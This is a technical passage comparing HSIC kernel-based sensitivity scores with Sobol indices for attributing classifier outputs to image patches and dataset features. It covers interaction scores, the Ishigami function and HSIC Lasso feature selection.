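The first model is the earlier example of the two eyes. The gradient and Occlusion both miss the eyes, while all the scores based on random masks detect them. The Gaussian kernel doesn't contribute to this detection, because the output takes only two values. Novello and colleagues motivate their method partly by showing that Occlusion fails on such joint effects, but they acknowledge that LIME, RISE and the Sobol method also handle these effects by perturbing several regions at once.

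Some gradient methods, such as Integrated Gradients, handle this model too. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the image. The output rises only on the first half of the path, so each patch gets a score of 0.5. SmoothGrad instead averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the image. Novello and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 times the input range. If we add that noise to the two fading levels, only about 2 in 10,000 draws bring their sum below 1, where the slope is nonzero.

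The second model is the three-patch model without patch 3. The output is 0.5 when patch 1 is visible and either 0.1 or 0.9 when it is hidden. D is −0.4 when patch 2 is visible and +0.4 when it is hidden, so the mean effect of patch 1 is zero. RISE and the first-order Sobol index therefore do not detect patch 1. Integrated Gradients does not detect it either, because the positive and negative slopes along the path cancel. HSIC does, because a constant 0.5 is a different distribution from an even mix of 0.1 and 0.9. The average similarity is 1 among outputs with patch 1 visible, 0.639 among those with it hidden and 0.726 between the two groups. The squared MMD is 1 + 0.639 − 2 · 0.726 = 0.187, and HSIC is one eighth of that, or 0.023.

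Occlusion and the gradient also detect patch 1 in this model, because they don't average over masks. They miss patch 2, which has no effect in the full image.

The third model is the exclusive-or network from earlier, which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two patches is visible. Each patch alone is independent of the output, so its HSIC is zero for any output kernel or bandwidth. Occlusion, the gradient and the total Sobol index all detect the effect. HSIC detects it only if the two patches are scored as a pair.

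Nonlinearity alone does not give HSIC an advantage over Sobol indices. The first model is nonlinear, and both Sobol indices register it. A first-order index is zero only if a patch's effects cancel in the mean, however complicated the network is.

For exact scores with fair bits and a Gaussian output kernel, a positive first-order Sobol index implies a positive HSIC, because distributions with different means are different. A positive HSIC implies a positive total Sobol index, because a patch can change the output's distribution only if it changes the output for at least one mask. HSIC can be positive when the first-order index is zero, as in the second model, and the total index can be positive when HSIC is zero, as in the exclusive or.

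Novello and colleagues write that HSIC captures more diverse information than variance-based indices and needs far fewer model evaluations. With binary masks, each claim holds against only one of the two Sobol indices. HSIC detects more than the first-order index with the same number of evaluations. It needs far fewer evaluations than the total index, but the exact total index detects every patch that HSIC detects and some that it misses.

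Both zeros in the table depend on effects balancing exactly. If each patch is visible with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, hiding patch 1 in the second model raises the mean output from 0.5 to 0.66, so the first-order index is no longer zero. In the exclusive or, the mean output becomes 0.3 with a patch visible and 0.7 with it hidden, so HSIC is no longer zero either. Effects are unlikely to balance exactly in a real network. In practice, it matters how often a patch changes the distribution strongly while moving the mean only a little, and this can't be measured on toy models.

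### Effects that appear in few masks

HSIC and the total Sobol index can also disagree about patches that both detect, especially when a large effect is rare. Suppose a patch changes the output for only a fraction ε of the settings of the other patches. The visible and hidden outputs then agree except for a share ε of their probability. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD is at most 2ε², so

HSIC(M_i, Y) ≤ ε² / 4

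however large the change may be. The numerator of the total Sobol index, in contrast, is proportional to ε and grows with the square of the change.

A patch that raises the logit by 10 in 2 per cent of the settings and otherwise has no effect has a total-index numerator of 0.02 · 100/4 = 0.5. For a patch that always raises the logit by 0.5, the numerator is 0.25/4 = 0.0625, so the total index ranks the patch with the rare effect first by a factor of eight. The first-order index reverses the order, with numerators of 0.01 and 0.0625. HSIC also ranks the patch with the constant effect first. It gives the patch with the rare effect a score of at most 0.0001. The other patch scores about 0.006 if the remaining variation of the logit is roughly normal with standard deviation 1 and the bandwidth is the median distance.

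Limiting the influence of extreme outputs helps when they come from strange, irrelevant masked images. However, the rare images may also be the important ones. For example, a network that recognises an object only when most of the picture is visible responds to very few randomly masked images, but those are the ones closest to the original photograph.

### The Ishigami function

The Ishigami function, the test model from the discussion of sample sizes, has an input that behaves like patch 1 in the second model:

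Y = sin(X_1) + a sin²(X_2) + b X_3⁴ sin(X_1)

The three inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π. Since sin(X_1) averages zero, the mean of Y is a/2 for every value of X_3, and the first-order Sobol index of X_3 is zero. But X_3 controls the size of the wave in X_1. With a = 7 and b = 0.1, the standard deviation of Y is 2.6 when X_3 = 0 and 8.0 when X_3 is at either end of its range. The exact Sobol indices, for this version and for one with a = 5, are:

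| Index | X_1 | X_2 | X_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, a = 7 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Total, a = 7 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| First-order, a = 5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Total, a = 5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Da Veiga tested the function with a = 7 and a fourth input that has no effect. (The printed formula omits the factor b, but the reported total index of about 0.25 for X_3 fits b = 0.1.) He computed Sobol indices, his MMD index and HSIC, repeating each estimate 50 times. For the two kernel scores, he used a Gaussian output kernel and the median heuristic. The Sobol and MMD estimates used 6,000 runs each time, and the HSIC estimates used 1,000.

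The MMD index gave X_3 an effect of its own, but the first-order Sobol index did not. HSIC ranked X_1 first, X_2 second and X_3 third, as the total Sobol index did. The first-order Sobol index ranked X_2 first, and its disagreement with HSIC comes from effects that change the output's distribution but not its mean.

Larsen and Alexanderian used a = 5 and report that their HSIC indices, a normalised version of HSIC and the total Sobol index all rank the inputs consistently. At that value, the exact total index of X_3 is slightly higher than that of X_2. If their ranking follows the exact values, X_3 on its own has a higher HSIC score than X_2, even though its first-order Sobol index is zero.

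HSIC cannot replace the total Sobol index in general, although it detects X_3 in this function. X_3 acts only together with X_1, but their interaction changes the spread of the output, so HSIC detects X_3 even when it is scored alone. In the exclusive or, which is also an interaction, each input has an HSIC of zero but a total index of 1.

The two kernel scores also gave different results for interactions. Da Veiga found large gaps between first-order and total MMD values for all three active inputs, including X_2, which has no interaction in the variance decomposition. He found practically no gap with HSIC. His intuition is that a first-order HSIC score already includes a very large family of influences, so an interaction appears only in highly complicated models.

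The input kernel is a second possible explanation. He used a Sobolev kernel for the inputs, which gives each pattern in an input a weight. In the simplest Sobolev kernel, the largest weight is 1/π², or about 0.10. The weight of an interaction between two inputs is the product of two such weights, so it is at most about 0.01. Interactions would then get low HSIC scores partly because of the kernel, whatever the model does. For a single fair mask bit, this difference between the two kernel scores disappears, since one is always twice the other.

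### Outputs that are not single numbers

Variance requires outputs that can be subtracted and squared, whereas HSIC requires only a measure of similarity between outputs. Suppose we record a classifier's label for each masked image instead of a logit. If we numbered the labels "cat", "dog" and "fox" as 1, 2 and 3, the variance would depend on that numbering. With an equality kernel, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the label probabilities with the patch shown and hidden. If showing a patch changes the probabilities of the three labels from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the squared MMD is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 and HSIC is 0.09.

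A variance-based score can do the same here by averaging the Sobol indices for "cat or not", "dog or not" and so on, with each index weighted by the variance of its output. Da Veiga shows that this average equals his normalised MMD index with the equality kernel. For fair mask bits, HSIC with that kernel therefore ranks the patches in the same order as the average.

Kernels save more work when the output is a curve or a distribution. Da Veiga scored six uncertain inputs of an epidemic model by their effect on whole infection curves, using samples of 200 runs and a kernel designed for time series. The most influential input was a growth parameter that sets the initial conditions. In another test, the model returned a probability distribution for each setting of five inputs. Separate Sobol analyses of the distribution's mean and standard deviation attributed 65 and 75 per cent of their variation,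 respectively, to the input X_5. HSIC with a kernel on distributions also ranked X_5 first, without requiring him to choose summary statistics in advance.

Variance-based scores can also handle structured outputs if one splits the outputs into numbers. In *Sensitivity analysis for sets*, Fellmann, Pasquier and colleagues (2023) studied maps of traffic pollution in a neighbourhood near Paris. They computed first-order Sobol indices at every point of the map, then averaged them, weighting each by the local variance. Wind direction accounted for 55 per cent of the total variance, the share of diesel vehicles for 32 per cent, wind speed for 4.5 per cent, the speed limit for 1.7 per cent and the traffic volume for less than 0.1 per cent.

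The point-by-point maps show how the relative importance of wind direction and diesel share varied across the neighbourhood, which a single score for the whole output would not show. The order of the inputs could therefore be different at a particular school or hospital. Fellmann and colleagues also treat the maps as sets and define kernel scores for them, which avoids splitting the map into points but gives one number per input for the whole map.

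### When variance is the better target

A Sobol index has a meaning that doesn't depend on a kernel. Its numerator, Var(E[Y | M_i]), is in squared units of the output. If M_i is a fair bit, twice the numerator's square root is the size of the average change in the output. For example, if Y is a logit and the numerator is 0.25, showing the patch changes the logit by 1 on average. An HSIC score of 0.05 with a Gaussian kernel can't be converted into a change in the logit this way, because it depends on the bandwidth and on the shapes of the output distributions with the patch shown and hidden.

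For independent inputs, Sobol indices also account for all of the output variance, so the first-order indices and the indices of all interactions sum to 1. In the pollution study, the first-order indices alone summed to nearly 1, from which Fellmann and colleagues conclude that the inputs hardly interact. Da Veiga proved that his MMD index allows a similar decomposition, and so does HSIC with suitable input kernels. The resulting shares also sum to 1, but they are shares of a quantity that the output kernel defines, so interactions can appear where the model has none.

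For the simplest additive model, Y = M_1 + M_2, the variance decomposition gives each patch 50 per cent and the interaction nothing. The possible outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the median heuristic gives σ = 1. With this bandwidth, the MMD decomposition gives each patch 35 per cent and the interaction 29 per cent. The interaction term appears because the patches' effects add up in Y, but not after the Gaussian kernel transforms Y. This is also why X_2 in the Ishigami function appeared to interact under the MMD index.

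The total Sobol index is better than a single-patch HSIC score for deciding which inputs can safely be ignored. An input with a low total index contributes little variance, either alone or in combination with others, so it can be fixed at a default value, as Da Veiga notes. A low HSIC score does not justify fixing a patch, because the patch may matter jointly with another, as in the exclusive or. The total index needs more model runs, but a fast approximation of the model can make them practical. In the pollution study, one simulation took about seven hours on 960 processor cores, so Fellmann and colleagues fitted a statistical approximation to 150 simulations and used it to compute the Sobol indices. The approximation reached only about 86 per cent on their measure of predictive accuracy.

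A first-order Sobol index can also detect a change in spread if it is applied to the output's squared distance from its mean. In the second two-patch model, the mean output is 0.5, and (Y − 0.5)² is 0 whenever patch 1 is visible and 0.16 whenever it is hidden. The first-order index of patch 1 therefore rises from 0 for Y to 1 for (Y − 0.5)². Both indices can be computed from the runs already made, with one measuring the effect on the average output and the other the effect on its variability.

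This approach requires knowing which kind of change to look for. A patch might alter the distribution without changing its mean or variance, for instance by turning a cluster of mid-range logits with a few extreme values into two separate groups. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel covers all such changes in one score, but the kernel's bandwidth determines how much each kind counts.

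## Scoring interactions between regions

A heat map of single-patch scores is blank for the exclusive-or network, although the two patches together determine the output. To find such joint effects, one can treat the two bits (M_i, M_j) as a single variable with four values and compute its HSIC with the output. The usual kernel for the pair is the product of the two single-patch kernels.

The HSIC of the pair is also positive when only one of the patches matters. It therefore seems natural to subtract the two single scores:

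HSIC((M_i, M_j), Y) − HSIC(M_i, Y) − HSIC(M_j, Y)

For most kernels, however, this difference doesn't measure interaction, and it can even be negative.

### Why subtraction fails for most kernels

Novello and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a function of three inputs, each uniform between 0 and 2. The output is 1 if x_1 is below 1 and exactly one of x_2 and x_3 is above 1, and 0 otherwise. The input x_1 has an effect of its own, because the output is always 0 when x_1 is above 1. The inputs x_2 and x_3 matter only together. This is the function from the discussion of estimation, where 10,000 random points gave single scores of 0.0179 for x_1 and almost zero for the other two. The same sample gives these results for the pairs:

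| Pair | HSIC of the pair, Gaussian kernel | After subtraction, Gaussian kernel | After subtraction, Sobolev kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 and x_2 | 0.0136 | −0.00435 | 0.0000077 |
| x_1 and x_3 | 0.0136 | −0.00430 | 0.0000028 |
| x_2 and x_3 | 0.00292 | 0.00291 | 0.000785 |

With the Gaussian kernel, both pairs that include x_1 have negative interaction scores, which are meaningless for a squared distance. With the Sobolev kernel, these pairs score almost zero, and only the pair x_2 and x_3 has a noticeably larger score. The column headings in the paper's table of differences are misprinted, but its text makes the pairs clear.

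The negative values come from the kernel of the input that adds nothing. Knowing x_1 and the output reveals nothing about x_2, so the average over x_2 factors out of every term in the HSIC formula:

HSIC((x_1, x_2), Y) = E[k(x_2, x_2')] · HSIC(x_1, Y)

The average similarity between two random values of x_2 is below 1. For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 on this range, it is 0.76, which matches the ratio of 0.0136 to 0.0179. The pair's score therefore contains only about three quarters of the effect of x_1, but the subtraction removes the full effect.

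Larsen and Alexanderian describe the same failure as a lack of monotonicity, since adding an input to a group can lower the group's HSIC. They trace it to the Gaussian kernel's RKHS, which doesn't contain the constant function. A function f(x_1), viewed as a function of the pair (x_1, x_2), is f(x_1) times the constant 1, so the product kernel's RKHS doesn't contain it. The equality kernel for mask bits does have the constant in its RKHS, but with too little weight. If a network responds to patch 1 and ignores patch 2, the pair has half the HSIC of patch 1, and subtracting the individual patches' HSICs gives an interaction score of minus half the HSIC of patch 1.

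### Kernels of the form 1 + k0

Da Veiga proved that HSIC splits cleanly into single effects and interactions under three conditions, provided that the kernels have finite averages:

1. The inputs are independent.
2. The kernel for a group of inputs is the product of one factor 1 + k0(x_i, x_i') for each input in the group.
3. Each k0 averages to zero, so that E[k0(x, X_i)] = 0 for every fixed x.

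The output kernel l can be any kernel. For two inputs, the proof takes a few lines. Write K for the group kernel (1 + k0(x_1, x_1'))(1 + k0(x_2, x_2')). Because the inputs are independent and each k0 averages to zero, the average of K over one of its two points is exactly 1. The second and third terms of the HSIC formula then become E[l(Y, Y')] and −2 E[l(Y, Y')], which leaves

HSIC((X_1, X_2), Y) = E[(K − 1) l(Y, Y')]

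Multiplying out K − 1 gives k0(x_1, x_1') + k0(x_2, x_2') + k0(x_1, x_1') k0(x_2, x_2'). The first two parts yield the single scores, so the subtraction leaves

HSIC_12 = E[k0(X_1, X_1') k0(X_2, X_2') l(Y, Y')]

This term can't be negative, because a product of kernels is a kernel, which makes the expectation the squared length of an average feature vector. It is zero whenever one of the two inputs is jointly independent of the other input and the output, as x_2 is in the example.

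With more inputs, the product has one term for each group A of inputs, and the general statement is

HSIC(X, Y) = Σ_A HSIC_A, where HSIC_A = Σ_B (−1)^(|A| − |B|) HSIC(X_B, Y)

The first sum runs over all groups and the second over all groups B inside A. |A| is the number of inputs in A. The alternating signs remove the effects of the smaller groups. For a pair, the formula reduces to the simple subtraction.

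Kernels that average to zero have an older use. Durrande (2011) constructed them for statistical approximations of expensive simulations, so that sensitivity analysis of the approximation would be easy. The recipe turns any kernel k into

k0(x, x') = k(x, x') − E[k(x, X)] · E[k(x', X)] / E[k(X, X')]

Averaging over x' makes the fraction equal to E[k(x, X)], which cancels the average of the first term. For a continuous input and a Gaussian kernel, the averages are integrals that may need numerical approximation. Sobolev kernels already average to zero when the input is uniform between 0 and 1, so the example's inputs only need rescaling to that range.

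For a fair mask bit the recipe needs no integrals. Take the equality kernel. Any fixed bit matches a random bit with probability 1/2, so E[k(x, X)] = 1/2 whether x is 0 or 1. Two random bits also match with probability 1/2. The fraction is therefore (1/2 · 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/2, and

k0(x, x') = 1/2 if the bits are equal, −1/2 if they differ

The factor 1 + k0 is 3/2 for equal bits and 1/2 for different ones. This is the equality kernel plus 1/2, the version Novello and colleagues use throughout. This simple form requires fair bits. If each patch were visible 90 per cent of the time, the same k0 would average 0.4 for a visible patch instead of zero, and the recipe would give a different kernel.

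### The score of a pair of patches

With k0 equal to plus or minus 1/2, the product of two such factors is 1/4 or −1/4. It is 1/4 if two masks agree about both patches or disagree about both, and −1/4 if they agree about only one. Now define a new bit D for each mask, which is 1 if the mask treats the two patches alike (both visible or both hidden) and 0 if it shows one and hides the other. The product is 1/4 exactly when two masks have the same D. D is itself a fair bit, so the pair score is half the HSIC of D:

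HSIC_ij = ½ HSIC(D, Y) = (1/16) MMD²(Y if the bits agree, Y if the bits differ)

One can therefore score a pair by splitting the outputs into two groups according to D, just as one scores a single patch by splitting them according to its own bit. The relation to HSIC(D, Y) also holds for the trace estimates, because the trace is linear in the input kernel and centring removes the constant. The estimated pair score is therefore also never negative, apart from rounding errors.

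In the exclusive-or network, the output is always 0 if the bits agree and always 1 if they differ. With the output kernel exp(−(y − y')²/0.5), two outputs in the same group have similarity 1 and two in different groups have similarity exp(−2) = 0.135. The squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 · 0.135 = 1.729, and the pair score is 1.729/16 = 0.108. The same kernel gives the following exact scores for other two-patch models:

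| Output Y | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_1 + M_2 − 2 M_1 M_2 (exclusive or) | 0 | 0 | 0.108 |
| min(M_1 + M_2, 1) (either patch is enough) | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| M_1 M_2 (both patches are needed) | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 M_1 + (1 − M_1)(0.1 + 0.8 M_2) | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| M_1 + M_2 (purely additive) | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.077 |

Two patches that can replace each other get the same pair score as two patches that are useful only together, but the mean outputs distinguish the two cases. When the bits agree, the mean output is 0.5 in both cases. When they differ, it is 1 if either patch is enough and 0 if both are needed.

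As in the MMD decomposition, the Gaussian output kernel gives the additive model an interaction term. Here the pair scores higher than either patch alone, because the output is 0 or 2 when the bits agree and always 1 when they differ. With the median heuristic's bandwidth of 1, the pair score falls to 0.022 and each single-patch score falls to 0.054.

A positive pair score therefore means that the distribution of the output depends on whether the two patches are treated alike. It doesn't show that their effects fail to add up. To test additivity, one can use a linear output kernel, for which the pair score is (1/16) times the squared difference between the two mean outputs. This is a quarter of the numerator of the second-order Sobol index, which measures the part of the variance that belongs to the pair alone:

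S_ij = (mean output if the bits agree − mean output if they differ)² / (4 Var(Y))

The index is 1 for the exclusive or and 0 for the additive model. Novello and colleagues point out that the total Sobol indices of Fel and colleagues can't locate interactions, but with fair mask bits the second-order index can, using the same network runs as HSIC.

Fellmann and colleagues reached a similar judgement in their pollution study. They list the interpretation of interactions as a weakness of HSIC indices and suggest that Sobol indices, or other variance-based indices, may work better for this.

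### The puma's whiskers

Novello and colleagues computed all pair scores for photographs and published four examples, in which they show the strongest pairs. They report the largest single score and the largest pair score for each:

| Photograph | Largest single score | Largest pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Snake | 40.6 | 19.6 |
| Mountain with skiers | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Puma | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| Roof | 18.8 | 6.3 |

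In the puma photograph, the highest-scoring single patch covers an eye and part of the forehead. The pair of left and right whisker patches scores higher, so they conclude that the interaction of the whiskers matters more for identifying the animal than the eye and forehead do. In the mountain scene, part of the mountain interacts with one of the skiers, and in the fourth photograph, two corners of the roof interact.

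Novello and colleagues hand-picked the examples, stating that not every image has significant interactions and that they made a "qualitative selection". The examples show that the method can produce readable results, but not how often a classifier relies on pairs of patches. The scale of the numbers is also unclear, since with these kernels a single-patch HSIC can't exceed 1/4.

Even on a known scale, comparing a pair with a single patch depends on an arbitrary choice. Multiplying k0 by any positive number a keeps the decomposition valid, but it multiplies every single-patch score by a and every pair score by a². With a = 1/2, the puma's eye patch would score 4.1 and its whisker pair 2.3, reversing their order. With a = 2, they would score 16.4 and 36.8, and the best pair in the skiing picture would also overtake the best patch, by 26.4 to 22.8.

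One argument for a = 2 is that, with a linear output kernel, it makes the terms equal the numerators of the Sobol indices, so a pair and a single patch count equally if they explain equal shares of the variance. Novello and colleagues use a = 1, which gives pairs half as much weight relative to single patches, so by that standard their comparison understates the importance of the whiskers. But the decomposition doesn't favour any value of a, so it can't by itself justify the claim that one interaction outweighs one patch. The choice of a doesn't affect how pairs rank against each other.

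The whisker result also doesn't show what kind of interaction the classifier uses. Novello and colleagues describe these interactions as occurring between regions that affect the output only when masked together. A high pair score doesn't establish that, because each whisker patch may also have a substantial effect alone. A simple check would be to run the network on the intact photograph, on copies with one whisker patch hidden, and on a copy with both hidden. If either whisker is enough, the classifier's score should drop much only when both are hidden.

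### Searching over a thousand pairs

A grid of d patches has d(d − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,176 for a 7 by 7 grid and 7,260 for an 11 by 11 grid. The masks and outputs already recorded are enough to score every pair, so the only extra computation is arithmetic on those records.

The larger problem is statistical. If no pair had any effect and we tested each of the 1,176 pairs at the 5 per cent level, about 59 would pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each pair must reach a p-value of about 0.00004. A permutation test needs more than 23,000 shuffles to produce a value that small, although the gamma approximation avoids the shuffling. Under that approximation, the cutoff for the kind of output in the four-mask example rises roughly fourfold. Since the cutoff shrinks in proportion to 1/n, detecting a weak interaction of a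 given size takes about four times as many masks as it would for a single pair chosen in advance.

The same problem affects comparisons between the largest pair score and the largest single score. The largest pair score is the highest of 1,176 noisy estimates, while the largest single score is the highest of only 49, so the pair score is more likely to be inflated by chance. Novello and colleagues don't report significance tests for the pairs in their photographs. A user who finds a striking pair can test that pair alone on a fresh set of masks, without a multiple-testing correction.

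Triples are harder still, and a 7 by 7 grid has 18,424 of them. The three-input example has a three-way interaction because x_1 switches the joint effect of x_2 and x_3 on and off. No pair that includes x_1 shows this. With equality kernels, and with each input replaced by a fair bit that records which half of its range it is in, the term for x_1 is 1/16, the term for x_2 and x_3 is 1/32, and the term for all three is 1/64. These are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the total, whereas the variance decomposition gives one third to each.

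### Total and Shapley indices

Instead of listing interactions, one can add them to the score of each patch. The total HSIC index of a patch is the sum of the shares of all groups that contain it:

S_Ti = 1 − HSIC(X_~i, Y) / HSIC(X, Y)

where X_~i again stands for all inputs except X_i. Da Veiga defined it by analogy with the total Sobol index, and *Hybrid Uncertainty Sensitivity Analysis Based on the HSIC for High-Dimensional Responses* (2026) uses the same formula. According to *Kernel-based sensitivity analysis for (excursion) sets* (2023), either the first-order or the total index can serve to screen out inputs without influence.

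Like total Sobol indices, total HSIC indices can sum to more than 1. Shapley effects avoid this by an idea from game theory. They add the inputs to a group one at a time, record how much each input raises the group's HSIC, and average over all possible orders. Da Veiga's HSIC version is

Sh_i = (1 / HSIC(X, Y)) · (1/d) Σ_A [ HSIC(X_A∪i, Y) − HSIC(X_A, Y) ] / C(d − 1, |A|)

where A runs over all groups without input i, including the empty one, and C(d − 1, |A|) is the number of such groups with the same size as A. He introduced these effects mainly for dependent inputs. If the inputs are independent, the formula amounts to splitting each interaction equally among its members, a property that *Kernel-based Global Sensitivity Analysis Obtained from a Single Data Set* (2022) describes for the variance-based version. The fair-bit form of the three-input example gives:

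| Index | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order HSIC | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Total HSIC | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.57 |
| Shapley-HSIC | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |

The total and Shapley indices both reveal x_2 and x_3, which the first-order index misses, but neither shows which inputs act together. Shapley-HSIC differs from Kernel SHAP, a popular attribution method. Da Veiga notes that the "kernel" in Kernel SHAP refers to an estimation procedure and is unrelated to an RKHS.

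Da Veiga emphasises that one sample of model runs is enough to estimate the HSIC of every group, but for image masks the estimates for large groups are very poor. The group kernel for all 49 patches is a product of 49 factors, each either 3/2 or 1/2. It equals 1.5^49, or about 425 million, for a mask compared with itself, but is typically below 0.001 for two random masks. In a sample of 1,536 masks, the comparisons of masks with themselves dominate the trace estimate, and they contain no information about which patches matter. Removing one patch divides their contribution by 1.5, so every patch gets a total index of almost exactly 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. For the same reason, every Shapley-HSIC effect would be close to 1/49.

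Leaving out the self-comparisons removes this bias but not the noise, because the informative comparisons are between masks that match on nearly all patches. Such pairs are about as rare in a random sample as the pairs needed to estimate total Sobol indices.

Novello and colleagues mention in a footnote that total HSIC indices brought no significant qualitative or quantitative advantage. They don't explain why, but it may be because the estimate is unstable for large groups of patches. A more practical summary would stop at pairs and add half of each pair's score to each of its two patches. This omits larger groups, but each term compares only two sets of outputs, and with fair bits each set covers about half of the masks.

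## Features in a dataset with correlated inputs

The columns of a dataset are usually correlated, unlike mask bits. For example, taller people tend to weigh more. One can still compute HSIC between a column and a model's output, using the n rows and the model's prediction for each. But a high score no longer shows that the model uses the column, because the column may only be correlated with another one that the model uses.

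### A feature that the model ignores

Let X_1 and X_2 be normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the model's output be Y = X_1. With linear kernels, HSIC is the squared covariance between an input and Y, so X_1 scores 1 and X_2 scores ρ². The first-order Sobol index gives the same values. For X_2, it is the variance of the mean output given X_2, which is Var(ρX_2) = ρ², divided by Var(Y) = 1.

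The total Sobol index, E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y), is zero for X_2, because Y doesn't vary once X_1 is known. For X_1 it is 1 − ρ², because X_2 already predicts part of the output. Gaussian kernels with bandwidth 1 give

HSIC(X_2, Y) = 1/√(9 − 4ρ²) + 1/3 − 2/√(9 − ρ²)

and setting ρ = 1 in this formula gives the score of X_1. For ρ = 0.8 the scores are:

| Score | X_1 (used) | X_2 (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
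| HSIC, linear kernels | 1 | 0.64 |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernels | 0.073 | 0.036 |
| First-order Sobol | 1 | 0.64 |
| Total Sobol | 0.36 | 0 |

With Gaussian kernels, the ignored feature still gets about half the score of the only feature in the model.

Correlation can also hide a feature that the model uses. If the output is Y = X_1 − ρX_2, the covariance of X_2 with Y is ρ − ρ = 0. Because X_2 and Y are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so HSIC is zero for any pair of kernels. The first-order Sobol index of X_2 is also zero, but its total index is ρ².

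HSIC computed on a dataset measures the statistical dependence between a feature and the model's output, which is sometimes useful even when the model doesn't use the feature. Suppose a lending model takes an applicant's occupation as an input but not their sex, and the two are correlated. An auditor checking whether the model's decisions differ between men and women needs a score that detects any dependence on sex.

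To find out what the model uses, one has to change a column and rerun the model. In the first example, shuffling X_2 among the rows while leaving X_1 in place changes no output, which shows that the model ignores X_2. Shuffling has a similar drawback to masking, since it can create rows unlike any in the data, such as a two-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms.

### Selecting features for a new model

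Statisticians also use HSIC to choose features before they train a model. Y is then the label they want to predict, and a feature can be useful even if no existing model uses it.

Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, start with all the features and compute one kernel on them together. They remove the features whose removal leaves the highest HSIC between the remaining features and the label, recompute the scores, and repeat. Removing 10 per cent of the remaining features at each step was a good compromise between speed and quality.

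Scoring features as a group can detect interactions that scoring them individually misses. In one test, the label was an exclusive or of two features, and the other 20 features were noise. Backward elimination found the two relevant features even in small samples, whereas forward selection with HSIC, which adds features one at a time, failed. In *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization*, Song, Smola and colleagues (2012) present the general framework and show that several existing selection methods are special cases of it.

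A high group HSIC doesn't guarantee that the features differ from one another. With a linear kernel on the features, the group's HSIC is the sum of the single scores, so a second copy of a good feature adds as much as the first. Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2012), in *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso*, address this with HSIC Lasso. The ordinary Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. HSIC Lasso applies the same idea to similarity matrices. It approximates the centred similarity matrix of the labels, L̄, by a weighted sum of the centred matrices K̄_k of the single features, and minimises

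½ ‖L̄ − Σ_k α_k K̄_k‖² + λ Σ_k α_k, with every α_k ≥ 0

The method keeps the features with positive weights α_k, and a larger λ keeps fewer. Multiplying out the square gives

½ HSIC(Y, Y) − Σ_k α_k HSIC(X_k, Y) + ½ Σ_k Σ_m α_k α_m HSIC(X_k, X_m) + λ Σ_k α_k

where each HSIC is a trace that has not been divided by n². The first term is constant. The second lowers the objective for features that depend strongly on the label. The double sum raises it when two features that depend on each other both have positive weights, which is how HSIC Lasso penalises redundancy.

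In the example Y = X_1 with linear kernels, the exact values turn the objective, apart from its constant, into

−α_1 − ρ²α_2 + ½(α_1² + α_2² + 2ρ²α_1α_2) + λ(α_1 + α_2)

For λ between 0 and 1 and ρ² below 1, the minimum is at α_1 = 1 − λ and α_2 = 0. At that point, increasing α_2 would raise the objective at the rate λ(1 − ρ²). HSIC Lasso therefore drops X_2, no matter how closely it is correlated with X_1.

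However, HSIC Lasso can select features that a model doesn't use. Suppose a credit model adds an applicant's mortgage and card debt, and the dataset also has a column for total debt that the model never reads. If all features have the same scale, HSIC Lasso applied to the model's output keeps total debt and drops mortgage and card debt. This is an efficient choice for training a new predictor, but it is wrong as an explanation of the credit model.

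HSIC Lasso also misses the exclusive or, because it compares the label with each feature separately. Both relevant features have an HSIC of zero with the label, so any positive weight on them raises the objective. But comparing features separately makes the problem convex, so an algorithm can find the best weights for thousands of features without getting stuck in a local optimum.

A user may then want to test whether the selected features matter. An ordinary p-value from the same data is too small, because the selection favoured features that look relevant in that sample. *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) derives tests that account for the selection, using HSIC estimates that are approximately normal in large samples.

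### Comparing scores between features

All the patches in a heat map share one kernel and one distribution of bits, so their raw HSIC scores are comparable. The columns of a dataset differ in kernel and distribution. With a linear kernel, recording height in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its HSIC by 10,000. Rescaling each column removes the effect of the units, but the score still depends on the shape of the distribution. With equality kernels, a binary feature that equals the output has an HSIC of 0.25 if it is 1 in half the rows, but only 0.032 if it is 1 in a tenth.

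*Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data* (2016) also notes that a larger raw HSIC need not mean a stronger association, and therefore uses normalised scores in HSIC Lasso. The usual choice is the index R² from earlier, which divides HSIC(X, Y) by √( HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y) ) and gives both binary features a score of 1. HSIC(X, Y) is the average product of two centred kernels, and HSIC(X, X) and HSIC(Y, Y) are the averages of their squares, so the index cannot exceed 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also keeps a correlation between −1 and 1. Meynaoui and colleagues use this index to rank the inputs of a simulation and cite the bound as an aid to interpretation.

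The normalised index is less suitable for comparing groups of features, because it can fall when a group gains a member. Its denominator grows with the variety of the inputs, even when that variety is unrelated to the output. Let X_1 and X_2 be independent fair bits with the equality kernel plus 1/2, and let Y = X_1. X_1 alone has R² = 1. Adding X_2 leaves the numerator at 1/4, since X_2 provides no information about Y, but raises the HSIC of the inputs with themselves from 1/4 to 9/16. R² therefore falls to 2/3, although the pair still determines the output.

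### Does HSIC lack an upper bound?

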